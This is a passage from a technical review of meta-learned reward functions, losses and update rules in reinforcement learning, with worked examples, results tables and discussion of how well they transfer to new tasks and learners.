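
The product is a meta-gradient, the derivative of performance after learning with respect to something that shaped the learning. The algorithm moves the reward's parameters a step of size $\beta$ along this gradient, the agent gathers more experience, and both updates repeat until training ends. This all happens on one task, within one lifetime.

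The derivation contains two approximations. Scoring $\theta'$ properly would require a fresh episode played with the new policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and weight each action by how much more or less probable the new policy makes it. They also treat the old parameters as fixed, although earlier versions of the learned reward helped produce them. The meta-gradient therefore accounts for only one policy update and largely omits any benefit that a reward produces a hundred updates later.

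### The same calculation for two levers

The smallest case has no states. An agent chooses once between lever A, which gives a primary reward of 1, and lever B, which gives 0. Its policy has a single parameter, the logit $\theta$, and it chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two levers are equally likely. The learned rewards $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ both start at zero, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. The agent uses the average update over both levers, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

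The average total reward is $p(1 + \eta_A) + (1-p)\,\eta_B$, and its slope with respect to the logit is

$$p(1-p)(1 + \eta_A - \eta_B) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25.$$

So the logit moves to 0.25, and the probability of choosing A, which is also the new policy's expected primary reward, rises to about 0.562. The derivative of this reward with respect to the logit is $0.562 \times 0.438 \approx 0.246$, and the derivative of the logit with respect to $\eta_A$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The meta-gradient for $\eta_A$ is their product, $0.246 \times 0.25 \approx 0.0615$, and for $\eta_B$ it is about $-0.0615$.

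As a check, setting $\eta_A$ to 0.1 from the start would have moved the logit to 0.275 and the probability to 0.5683 instead of 0.5622. The difference is 0.0061, about a tenth of 0.0615.

With $\beta = 1$, the learned rewards become 0.0615 for A and −0.0615 for B. The next policy update raises the probability of A to 0.629, compared with 0.622 under primary reward alone. The gain is small, and here the learned reward does little more than enlarge the agent's steps. It is more useful when the agent learns from single pulls. With primary reward alone, the agent learns nothing from pulling lever B, because the reward of zero makes the whole update zero. With a learned reward of −0.0615, the same pull moves the logit towards A. Nothing in the calculation limits the growth of $\eta_A$, however. In their networks, Zheng and colleagues cap the learned reward between −1 and 1.

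### Atari games and delayed rewards

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, using the change in score as the primary reward. The baseline was A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that also learns a value function to make its updates less noisy. Each agent played for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. Adding a learned reward improved the result on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine of them, on a scale based on human scores.

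The comparison favours the new method somewhat. For every game, Zheng and colleagues tried six weights for the learned reward and four values of another setting and plotted the best result, while the baseline kept its default settings. They also chose games that A2C learned to play well, but slowly enough to leave room for improvement. A second baseline gave the agent a small constant bonus for every step it stayed alive, which helps in shooting games. The learned reward did better than this baseline except in *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*. The learned reward for most actions also varied a great deal over an episode, so it did more than favour certain actions by a fixed amount.

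The other tests used five simulated bodies that have to learn to move forward: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Zheng and colleagues made the task harder by delivering the accumulated primary reward only every 20 steps, so it was hard to link the reward to particular movements. The agent received the learned reward at every step. The learned reward clearly improved on PPO, another standard policy-gradient algorithm, for four of the bodies and made Ant worse. Unlike in the Atari tests, they did not tune settings for each body, which makes this result more convincing.

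In a further test, they removed the primary reward from the policy's updates, so that it affected the agent only through the learned reward. For three of the bodies, the agents did about as well as with both rewards. Hopper did worse and HalfCheetah did better. A survival bonus could not have produced these results, because an agent rewarded only for staying upright has no reason to go anywhere.

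### A reward function with a memory

A reward function trained alongside one agent on one task may be of no use to anyone else. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went back to the many lifetimes of the box world. At the start of each lifetime, the agent gets a new random policy and a new task from some distribution. The reward function is all that carries over. The agent trains on the learned reward alone, and the outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to maximise

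$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[G^{\text{life}}\right], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the random starting policy, $\mathcal{T}$ is the task, and $T$ is the number of steps in the lifetime. The sum adds up primary reward and continues across episode boundaries.

The learned reward is a recurrent network whose memory lasts for the agent's entire lifetime. At each step it receives the state, the action, the primary reward and whether the episode has just ended. Because it has a memory, the reward for a state can depend on what the agent has already found there. In the vending-machine example, the reward $w$ for taking a chip stayed the same when the machine was empty. A recurrent reward could drop once chips stopped producing grapes, if some training lifetimes had included empty machines.

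The longer horizon makes the meta-gradient expensive. An early reward influences every later policy, so the exact calculation would have to run backwards through a lifetime of up to thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues go back through only five. To account for the rest of the lifetime, they train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, which predicts how much primary reward is still to come. After $n$ steps its prediction replaces the missing remainder of the sum:

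$$G_t^{\text{life}} \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n}),$$

where $\tau$ is the history so far. The network learns by temporal-difference updates, like the table of values for the chip machine, except that its forecasts extend past the end of an episode. If an agent learns something early that will be useful for the next forty episodes, the forecast can rise immediately, and the reward that encouraged the discovery gets credit.

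The reward function was updated 200,000 times, with 64 lifetimes running in parallel. For one of the smaller worlds, a five-by-five room with lifetimes of at most 500 steps, those settings work out to at least half a million lifetimes. That is a lot of experience for such a small room, but far less than the 10.8 million lifetimes used in the box-world search, and it produces a network with thousands of weights instead of a few numbers.

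### What the rewards came to encode

Zheng and colleagues designed four sets of tasks so that a good reward would need to contain particular knowledge. After training the reward functions, they gave each one to new agents and averaged the results over 30 runs. The comparison agents learned from primary reward, with or without an exploration bonus, and started every lifetime with no knowledge from previous ones. We would therefore expect the learned rewards to have some advantage, and their content is more informative than the size of that advantage.

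In Empty Rooms, one invisible goal square among four rooms gives a reward. It stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. The learned reward favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. Two hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited states and one for curiosity, encouraged exploration just as well but continued to do so after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration at that point because every training lifetime had contained exactly one goal.

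Random ABC is a single room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent touches one. In each lifetime of 50 episodes, A is worth a fixed amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward was negative for B from the beginning. It led the agent to try A and C in the first two episodes and then return to whichever had given more reward. In one lifetime, where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, it led the agent back to A from the third episode on. The agent's performance was close to that of a hand-written strategy that does the same thing.

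In this world, the objective has to cover a lifetime. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an outer loop that scored single episodes would count a visit to A as a loss. But the better of the two is worth about 0.396 on average, so an agent that tries each once and then repeats the better choice for 48 episodes averages about 0.385 per episode, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always picks C.

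Key-Box puts the same three prizes in boxes and adds a key, which is worth nothing itself but opens all the boxes. Everything changes position between episodes, so there are more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on primary reward never learned to open a box. New agents trained on the learned reward learned to fetch the key and then explored the boxes almost optimally. The key is like the poker chips in Wolfe's experiments, except that each chimpanzee had to learn the value of a chip for itself, while these agents got the key's value from the experience of earlier agents.

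In the last set of tasks, A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after each swap. A few episodes before a swap was due, the learned reward turned negative for the choice that still earned the most primary reward. This made the agent's policy more random, so it had less to unlearn when the values changed, and it collected more primary reward over its lifetime. If a swap did not come on schedule, the same penalty would weaken a policy that was still right, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that case.

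In ablation tests, a reward network that received only the current step as input did much worse than one with a memory of the agent's lifetime. Replacing the lifetime objective with a single episode's return hurt performance in every set of tasks except Empty Rooms, where finding the goal already brings reward within the same episode.

### New controls and new learners

A reward function specifies what an agent should achieve but not how, so it should still work when the agent's controls change. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC with reward functions trained on agents that had four moves. Some new agents had their controls reversed, so that left moved them right and up moved them down. Others had four extra diagonal moves. Both groups learned successfully from the old reward functions, which depended on how the agent's state changed and very little on which action caused the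 change.

The reward also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained on actor-critic agents, which combine policy gradients with a value function. This result is significant because Singh and colleagues had defined the best reward relative to a particular learner, so a reward that suited one might not suit another.

Zheng and colleagues compared their learned rewards with two methods that transfer the policy itself instead. MAML trains starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. RL² trains a recurrent policy that runs for a whole lifetime and adapts through its memory.

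| | Learned reward | MAML | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a new lifetime | Poor, because the policy is random | Good | Good |
| After learning, same controls | Better than MAML, close to RL² | Worst of the three | Best overall |
| Reversed controls | Still useful | Poor | Poor |
| Additional moves, or Q-learning | Still useful | No clear way to apply it | No clear way to apply it |

When the controls are unchanged, RL² is the better choice because its agent already knows how to walk around a grid, while an agent with a learned reward has to discover this again in every lifetime. The learned reward has an advantage only when the old policy no longer fits the new agent. The tests also changed only the learner. The room still had three objects with values from the same ranges, so the tests do not establish that the reward would help with a fourth object or a different kind of task. The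 same question about new tasks applies to learned update rules, which replace more of the algorithm than its reward.

### Rewards for practice

In the work described so far, the primary reward was available throughout training. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) adapted the 2018 method to agents that alternate between matches, which give primary reward, and practice, which gives none, as when a tennis player hits balls against a wall. The agent learns from the primary reward during matches and from a secondary reward during practice. The meta-gradient adjusts the secondary reward so that the policy produced by practice does better on match data. In the notation used above, match play updates $\theta$ to $\theta'$, practice updates $\theta'$ to $\theta''$, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the match score of $\theta''$ with respect to $\eta$.

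Rajendran and colleagues examined the learned practice reward in a corridor of eight squares. The agent started at the left end with a piece of trash, earned 1 for taking it to a bin at the right end, and could then walk back to pick up more. They froze the agent's policy at two points in training and let the practice reward converge each time. Before the agent had learned anything, the practice reward increased towards the right end, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. After 200 matches, when the agent could reliably deliver one load, the practice reward was highest at the left end with empty hands. The agent could reach that state only by delivering the first load and walking back, and it had not yet mastered walking back.

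The best reward in the corridor changed because the agent had progressed, even though the task and the learning algorithm stayed the same. A reward function that suits a beginner may therefore need to change as the agent improves.

Rajendran and colleagues then used two games in which practice differed from the match. In *Pong* practice, a wall replaced the opponent's paddle and always returned the ball at the angle it arrived. In *PacMan*, the practice maze had no ghosts. Both agents improved faster per match with practice than without it. Practising on a fixed random reward worked very badly, so extra time with the game controls does not explain the improvement.

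A stronger baseline used a network trained to predict the match score, with its predictions as the practice reward. In *PacMan*, where eating pellets is useful in both practice and matches, this baseline learned much faster at first but ended slightly below the meta-gradient method. In *Pong* it did worse. When Rajendran and colleagues counted practice steps as well as match steps, practice in *Pong* was even more efficient than playing additional matches, perhaps because a wall is easier to play against than an opponent. In *PacMan*, additional matches were better because the practice maze has no ghosts, so the agent cannot learn to avoid them there.

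The practice reward is still learned from matches. If an agent almost never scores, the match data contain little information about which practice would help. Rajendran and colleagues name very sparse primary rewards as an open problem.

### Blending in a designer's advice

Designers often have some idea of how to do a task, and a method that learns rewards from nothing ignores it. In 2023 Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proposed to learn how much of the designer's advice to use. The designer supplies an auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which may be bad, and the agent trains on

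$$r_\varphi(s,a) = \varphi_1(s,a) + \varphi_2(s)\, r_p(s,a) + \varphi_3(s)\, r_{\text{aux}}(s,a),$$

where $r_p$ is the primary reward. The first term is a free learned reward, and the other two weights can vary from state to state. An outer loop adjusts all three to maximise the primary return of the policy that results. It also adjusts the agent's discount and penalises high values of it. An agent with a low discount looks only a short way ahead, so this favours rewards that indicate quickly whether an action was good.

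Potential-based shaping is the usual safe way to include such advice, but Gupta and colleagues argue that it helps policy-gradient learners very little. With the two levers, each episode lasts one step, so shaping subtracts the same potential $\Phi$ from the reward for A and for B. The average update remains 0.25 whatever $\Phi$ is, but the variance changes. Without shaping, a pull of A moves the logit by 0.5 and a pull of B moves it by 0. With $\Phi = 0.5$, both pulls move it by 0.25, so the variance is zero. With $\Phi = 2$, a pull of A moves it by −0.5 and a pull of B by 1, so the variance is nine times its value without shaping. Gupta and colleagues prove in general that shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can increase the variance of the gradient estimate.

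Their method, BARFI, also differs from the earlier ones in how it computes the meta-gradient. Instead of following one or a few policy updates, it asks where the agent's learning would finally settle. At that point the average update $\Delta(\theta, \varphi)$ is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to bring the update back to zero, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \varphi}.$$

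The lever example needs a small change before this applies, because a policy that always gains from choosing A more often never settles. Subtracting a penalty of $0.1\,\theta^2$ from the agent's objective makes learning stop at a logit of about 0.99, where the probability of A is 0.73. The formula gives a derivative of about 0.68 for this resting point with respect to $\eta_A$, compared with 0.25 for the single update calculated earlier. The method saves memory because it needs no record of the agent's earlier updates, but it assumes that learning has settled. For large networks, Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series.

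They tested it with good and bad advice on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score at most 500. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley, and a score near 1 is close to optimal.

| Use of the advice | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, partly useful advice |
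|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added to the primary reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simply adding the advice to the reward worked at least as well as BARFI when the advice was good, but it did very badly when the advice was bad, whereas BARFI's performance fell only slightly. A designer who cannot tell in advance whether the advice is good would therefore do better with BARFI.

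The failure in the bottom row doesn't count against the form of shaping that Ng and colleagues proved safe, in which the potential depends only on states. The advice in these experiments concerned actions, and Gupta and colleagues blame the failure on this difference. When the potential depends on the action, the sum telescopes so that the shaped return following an action includes minus the advice for that action. The agent is penalised where the designer meant to reward it, so good advice ruins its performance and bad advice can produce a perfect score.

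A grid world recreates the problem of the circling bicycle. The goal is worth 100. To help the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 50 for passing through the centre, but the agent can collect it repeatedly by going in circles. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, which turned it into a penalty. In a simulated HalfCheetah, the added term was a penalty for using the joints' motors. All the methods worked with the original penalty, but when Gupta and colleagues made it four times larger, only BARFI and a variant of it made progress.

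The learned reward can also compensate for faults in the learning algorithm. Most policy-gradient programs leave out a discount factor that the mathematics requires, which biases their updates. Gupta and colleagues prove that some reward function would make the faulty update equal the correct one. They prove only that such a function exists, and the one they construct uses the true values of actions, which nobody knows at the start.

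### No guarantee that the best policy survives

Every method so far changes the reward while the agent is learning. A review by Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out when this is safe. A changing reward can still preserve the optimal policies if it has the form

$$F_k(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s),$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the potential in use at step $k$. The agent subtracts the potential that applied when it left a state and adds the one that applies when it arrives in the next. Each potential then cancels in the sum, as in the original theorem, even though the potential keeps changing. The potentials must also stay bounded, or have a fixed value at the end of an episode. The source of the changes does not matter, so an outer loop could supply them. If they depend on the agent's own learning, however, the guarantee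 no longer covers the original task alone. It applies to a larger problem whose states include the condition of the learner.

None of the learned rewards in this line of work has that form. The 2018 method adds an arbitrary function of state and action to the primary reward. In the 2019 method, the learned reward replaces the primary reward in the agent's updates. Bahrpeyma points out that with a replacement, the question of whether the original optimum is preserved does not arise unless someone proves how the two rewards are related. Practice rewards also replace the primary reward, but only between matches. BARFI keeps the primary reward but multiplies it by a learned weight, which could be zero or negative in some states.

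Zheng and colleagues partly intend this because, as Singh and colleagues argued, changing the optimum can help a limited agent. Restricting the reward to potential-based shaping would rule out both the help and the harm.

These methods rely on measurement rather than a guarantee, since the outer loop moves the reward towards whatever has been producing more primary reward. Gupta and colleagues describe their objective as ensuring that bad advice will not lead to unintended behaviour. This holds for the objective's exact solution if the reward function is flexible enough and the agent's learning converges, but an actual run follows estimated gradients in small steps and may stop short of that solution.

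The two levers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the learned reward for B starts at 2. The agent learns to choose B, because B's total reward is 2 and A's is 1. The meta-gradient correctly points toward a lower reward for B. But by the time the agent chooses A only once in a hundred pulls, the meta-gradient has shrunk to about 0.0001, more than six hundred times smaller than the 0.0615 of the first example. An agent learning from single pulls would also receive A's primary reward only about once in a hundred pulls. A bad enough learned reward can therefore keep the agent from getting the experience that would correct that reward, even on the task the reward was trained on.

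## How far learned training signals carry beyond their training tasks, 2018 to 2025

An outer loop fits a reward to its training tasks, so good results on those tasks don't show how well the reward will work elsewhere. A reward that works in one kind of new situation may fail in another.

### Four ways for a situation to be new

Suppose an outer loop has learned to reward agents for taking chips, using many vending machines that all exchange chips for grapes. Four different things could then change:

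- The machine is of the usual kind but stands in a new place. This is a new task from the same distribution.
- The machine accepts slugs and rejects chips, which makes this a new kind of task.
- The machine still takes chips, but the agent has to push the handle down instead of lifting it. The task is the same and the dynamics are new, because the same actions have different effects.
- Nothing in the room changes, but the agent has another network, learning algorithm or set of moves. It is a new learner.

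Zheng and colleagues explained the transfer in their 2019 experiments by the fact that a reward specifies what to achieve and leaves the agent to find out how. In the chip machine example, if the handle has to go down, a policy of lifting it is useless, but a reward for collecting chips is still right. That reward is also still right for a new learner. If the machine takes slugs instead of chips, the policy and the reward are both wrong, and the reward may do more harm because it keeps training the agent to collect chips. If this explanation is correct, learned rewards should do well with new dynamics and new learners but have no special advantage on new kinds of task.

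In many of the studies that report wide transfer, however, the learned signal was a loss or an update rule rather than a reward. In a policy-gradient update, a learned reward changes only the return, while a learned loss replaces the whole expression that the agent differentiates. A learned update rule also determines what the agent should predict about its future.

Learned losses and update rules usually still receive the primary reward as an input on the new task. At the slug machine, an agent with a good general update rule would learn to collect slugs because they lead to grapes. This would show that a way of learning from reward had transferred, but a direct test of whether a learned preference transfers requires a learned reward.

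### Unseen mazes and longer poles

In *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (2021), Zou, Ren and colleagues learned a safe, potential-based reward. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which is unknown for a new maze, so they used MAML to train a network to estimate it. For each training maze, one gradient step moves the network's estimate towards that maze's optimal values. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to make the estimate after that step as accurate as possible.

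The experiments used three families of tasks. The first was CartPole, where pole length varied from 0.25 to 5, with 500 poles for training and 40 unseen ones for testing. The second was a set of eight-by-eight mazes, with 1,000 for training and 40 for testing. The third was CoinRun, a platform game played from the screen image, with 2,000 levels for training and 1,000 for testing.

Agents used the potential on a new task in two ways. In the first, the agent kept the whole network, including its estimates of which actions were better, and went on adjusting it, so part of a policy carried over with the reward. In the second, a new agent with random weights learned from the primary reward plus the shaping bonus, while the potential stayed fixed. Only the reward carried over in this second test, and in all three families agents with the learned bonus learned faster than agents without one.

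In the mazes, the learned potential also beat the usual hand-written potentials based on distance to the goal, perhaps because those distances ignore walls. When Zou and colleagues used a network with random weights as the potential, the agents' median return stayed at zero throughout the experiment. A bad potential can therefore delay learning a great deal, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

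The experiments also tested the recurrent rewards of Zheng and colleagues. These did worse with the same amount of training experience but caught up when given much more, so the difference is mainly in sample efficiency.

The pole experiment tests new dynamics, since a long pole falls differently from a short one. But the training and test poles came from the same range of lengths, so the test stayed within the training distribution, and the results don't show what happens with a pole of length 8. The evidence on transfer to new learners is stronger. Zou and colleagues trained the potential with agents that could only push the cart left or right, then gave it to agents that chose a force on a continuous scale and learned with a different algorithm, DDPG. These agents reached the maximum score sooner than agents with any of the other forms of shaping, or with none.

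This is limited evidence about secondary rewards in general, because the primary reward was present throughout to correct the bonus. The agents therefore could not have developed a lasting preference for something the primary reward did not favour.

### A reward function that acts as an agent

In *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, Pappalardo, Ramele and Santos (2024) used a learned reward in place of the primary reward to update agents that controlled a simulated robot arm.

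They also avoided meta-gradients by treating the reward function as a reinforcement-learning agent. Its observation is everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, its action is the secondary reward it gives the arm's policy at each step, and its own reward is the primary reward that the policy later receives. At first the secondary rewards vary randomly around an average. If a higher secondary reward at some step leads to a better policy, the reward function becomes more likely to give a higher one in similar circumstances. A secondary reward can't affect the policy until the policy's next update, so the method ignores any primary reward received before then when evaluating it.

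This is simpler than differentiating through the policy's learning, and it works even where no derivative exists. But it is noisy, because the outer loop has to learn by trial and error how each reward affects the policy.

The tasks came from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which the arm does things like open windows and close drawers. The agent could not observe where the goal was and had to find it by trial and error. In training, the outer loop scored the reward function with shaped rewards, which designers wrote to give the arm frequent guidance. At test time, only a sparse reward was available. It was −0.2 at the end of a failed episode and, on success, 1 minus 0.7 times the fraction of the episode elapsed, so an arm that succeeded halfway through received 0.65. The learned reward network received only this sparse reward as input in both training and testing.

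A thesis by Pappalardo on the same project gives a practical reason for using a learned reward. A robot maker can install extra sensors and write detailed rewards in its own laboratory, but not everywhere its robots will later work. A learned reward could provide some of the laboratory's guidance in those places.

Every new agent started with random weights and had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn, during which its policy was updated only twice. The first tests varied only positions, such as where the door stood. Researchers call this parametric variation. Each reward function was trained on 50 positions, and the tests included 50 others. The table gives success rates in percent after the two updates. Where it gives two numbers, there is one for each set of positions.

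| Reward the agent learned from | Closing a door | Reaching a point | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse primary reward | 3 | 3 | Under 1 |
| Shaped primary reward | 12 and 13 | 19 | 3 |
| Learned reward | 83 and 85 | 23 | About 20 |

The learned rewards worked as well on new positions as on old ones. They also beat the shaped rewards that had trained them, which fits Singh and colleagues' view that the best reward depends on the learner and its lifetime. The outer loop trained its reward for an agent that updates its policy twice, while the MetaWorld designers did not write theirs for such an agent. The advantage depends heavily on the task. For reaching, it is only four percentage points, with standard deviations of about two or three, and each learned-reward figure averages only three training runs.

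Pappalardo also notes that an agent's improvement within a lifetime does not show that the reward function had identified the task. The function may have learned to reward movements that help wherever the door is.

### From opening doors to closing them

MetaWorld also tests transfer to new kinds of task, called non-parametric variation. In its ML10 benchmark, an outer loop trains on ten classes of task, including opening a door, closing a drawer and pushing a puck, and the test uses five others, including closing a door, opening a drawer and pulling a lever. On these five, updates using the learned rewards improved the random starting policies a little, but Pappalardo and colleagues report success rates far below those on the training classes, and the thesis describes them as very low.

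Pappalardo points out that even an ideal reward could not teach some of these tasks from scratch in only two updates. But the agents on the training classes did considerably better with the same number of updates. A reward trained on doors alone had also taught new agents to close a door more than 80 percent of the time, so two updates are enough for at least that class when the reward is suitable.

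The thesis compares the learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy, RL² and a simplified version of MAML. RL² succeeded in nearly half the attempts on the ten training classes and in almost none on the five new ones. MAML's success rate fell from almost 60 percent on the training classes to 33 percent on the new ones, which was still far better than the learned reward achieved there. MAML's success did not rise as it gathered experience, so the 33 percent came from the policy it started with. That policy had already learned to move an arm around a table, which is useful in most of these problems, while the agents with a learned reward started from random movements.

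If a reward mainly specifies what to achieve, that could explain why the learned reward failed. Closing a drawer and opening one need nearly the same skills but have opposite goals. A learned reward function that rewarded inward movement would therefore train an agent to do the wrong thing when the new task is to open the drawer. Pappalardo and colleagues did not analyse the rewards in this way, so this is only a possible explanation.

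They also tried learning an advantage function instead of a reward. An advantage function scores each action on its own, whereas a reward also gives credit to the actions that came before it. The learned advantages did slightly better than the learned rewards, but the difference was significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training classes. Like the learned rewards, they failed on the five new classes of task.

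Zou and colleagues also did not expect their potentials to carry over to essentially different tasks, such as those of a robot hand that has to push, slide and press.

Curiosity is a more promising basis for a reward that has to work on many kinds of task. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched through short programs that calculated a curiosity reward from the agent's experience. The programs could combine neural networks with parts such as memory buffers and nearest-neighbour searches. The search found two new programs that matched or outperformed published curiosity rewards on problems as different as navigating a grid, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated ant walk.

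Such a program rewards whatever is new to the agent, without any knowledge of doors or grapes. This helps in most places where an agent has to explore, and the primary reward still determines what the agent should do with its discoveries. Ziki (2026), in *Meta-learning adaptive intrinsic reward weighting for curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, learned only how heavily to weight an existing curiosity reward. The learned weighting also helped on a task whose objective differed from those in training, but all the tests used one family of grid worlds. Ziki claims only that the method could save tuning on new tasks with similar mechanics.

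### A loss that never sees the state

The clearest early success on new kinds of task came from a learned loss. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, call their method MetaGenRL. Its loss $L_\eta$ is a recurrent network with about 15,000 parameters, while each agent that it trains has 384,000. The network reads an episode backwards, from the last step to the first, so that it can judge an action by what followed. The policy then takes a step that lowers the loss:

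$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta.$$

To find out whether the step helped, MetaGenRL uses a critic $Q$, a network that estimates the value of actions from the primary reward. It adjusts the loss along

$$\nabla_\eta\, Q\big(s, \pi_{\theta'}(s)\big),$$

which is the direction that would make the updated policy choose actions of higher estimated value. This is a meta-gradient like the one for learned rewards, but the critic replaces the primary return of an actual episode, so the method can reuse old experience.

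At each step, the loss receives the primary reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would choose, the time and two value estimates. It does not receive the state, so it cannot learn to reward particular objects, such as chips or doors. Kirsch and colleagues did not test a version without the primary reward because they expected it to be disastrous in any new environment.

They trained the loss on some simulated bodies and used it to train new agents on others. In Cheetah and Hopper an agent has to run or hop forward, and in Lunar it has to land a spacecraft. The table shows average returns in environments that the outer loop had never used. PPO and DDPG are standard algorithms that people designed, and they learned each test environment directly. (The DDPG figures include a later version, TD3.)

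| Training environments | New environment | MetaGenRL | RL² | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar, Cheetah | Hopper | 2,363 | 5 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| Cheetah, Hopper | Lunar | 18 | −479 | 187 | 288 |
| Cheetah, Lunar, Walker, Ant | Hopper | 2,452 | – | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| Cheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | Lunar | −148 | – | 187 | 288 |
| Lunar, Hopper, Walker, Ant | Cheetah | 3,106 | – | 1,455 | 8,315 |

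On Hopper, the learned loss beat PPO, while RL² earned almost no reward despite having more than eight times as much training experience. RL² did perform well in environments it had trained on. It scored 283 on Lunar when that was one of them, close to DDPG's result.

Kirsch and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. MetaGenRL keeps the policy separate from the learning rule, the rule has few parameters, and many agents in several environments share it. Their experiments do not test these reasons separately, or rule out the simpler explanation that an agent trained by MetaGenRL learns in the new environment for a million steps, with the primary reward always available, whereas RL² enters it with frozen weights. Any reasonable learning rule would make some progress under MetaGenRL's conditions. Their comparison algorithm, a simple policy-gradient method, reached 1,804 on Hopper,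 so the learned part of MetaGenRL accounts for perhaps 560 of its 2,363 points. On Lunar, the same algorithm scored 168, and MetaGenRL's learned loss scored lower.

Training on more environments did not reliably help either. Going from two environments to four, with twice as many agents, slightly raised the result on Hopper and lowered it on Lunar. Both added environments involved walking bodies, so training on them may be of little use for Lunar, where the task is to land a spacecraft.

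### From toy worlds to Atari and NetHack

Later work on whole update rules gives stronger evidence that varied training tasks help learned signals transfer. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Learned Policy Gradient, a rule that uses rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and a list of numbers the agent predicts in each state to update both the agent's policy and those predictions. The predictions have no preset meaning, but during training they came to serve much the same purpose as a value function. The outer loop trained the rule only on toy problems, such as small grid worlds and chains of states with delayed rewards. Agents that learned by the resulting rule outperformed humans on 14 Atari games. The number of games on which they did so increased as the researchers added toy environments to the training.

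*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) replaced the toy problems with 57 Atari games. The learned rule outperformed existing algorithms on those games, averaging 13.86 times the human level when the best and worst quarters of the results are left out. Its results on games outside the training set are more relevant here. It outperformed the published algorithms on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack. Performance on ProcGen rose with the number of Atari games used in training. A rule learned from 57 grid worlds did much worse than one learned from 57 Atari games, so the complexity of the training environments must matter as well as their number.

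These rules transfer further than any learned reward in the literature so far, but they don't specify which outcomes in a game are good, so they still need the score of each new game.

### What the signal takes as input

Much of this pattern follows from what each learned function receives as input. The potentials of Zou and colleagues depend only on the state, so they can train an agent with any set of actions if its observations have the same form. The rewards of Pappalardo and colleagues also take the action as input, so according to the thesis they may not suit an agent with different actions. Learned losses and update rules do not receive the state, so they can be transferred between games with completely different screens, but they cannot store knowledge of which states are worth reaching.

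The explanation that a reward specifies what to achieve has good support when the task stays the same and the learner changes. Agents that chose a continuous force learned from a potential trained with agents that could push in only two directions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, agents with reversed controls learned from the old rewards, while the old policies failed.

The evidence does not support the general claim that training signals transfer better than policies. On reaching tasks with new positions, performance did not drop with the learned reward and dropped a lot with the RL² policy, but it barely dropped with the MAML policy. On the five new classes in ML10, the best method transferred a policy. The successes of MetaGenRL and its successors could also be due to their agents' continued learning from the primary reward and, for the update rules, to the many varied training environments.

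The ML10 comparison might also have a different result if agents had more than eight episodes to learn. Such a short lifetime favours methods that start with a competent policy, and the learned reward was the only one of the three methods whose agents improved with experience on all the training sets. Pappalardo suggests longer lifetimes, or having the outer loop learn a starting policy together with the reward, so that a new agent could already move its arm when the reward began to train it.

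## Goals stored inside a trained agent, from 2016

The RL² agents that failed on nearly all of ML10's new tasks had only implicit rewards, stored in their weights and memory. Such an agent can learn a goal that nobody wrote down, and people may discover that the goal is wrong only when the situation changes.

### Learning with frozen weights

*RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), and *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), introduced the method in the same month. Both groups trained recurrent networks as policies. At each step, the network receives the latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed, then outputs a new action. Its memory resets only when a new task begins.

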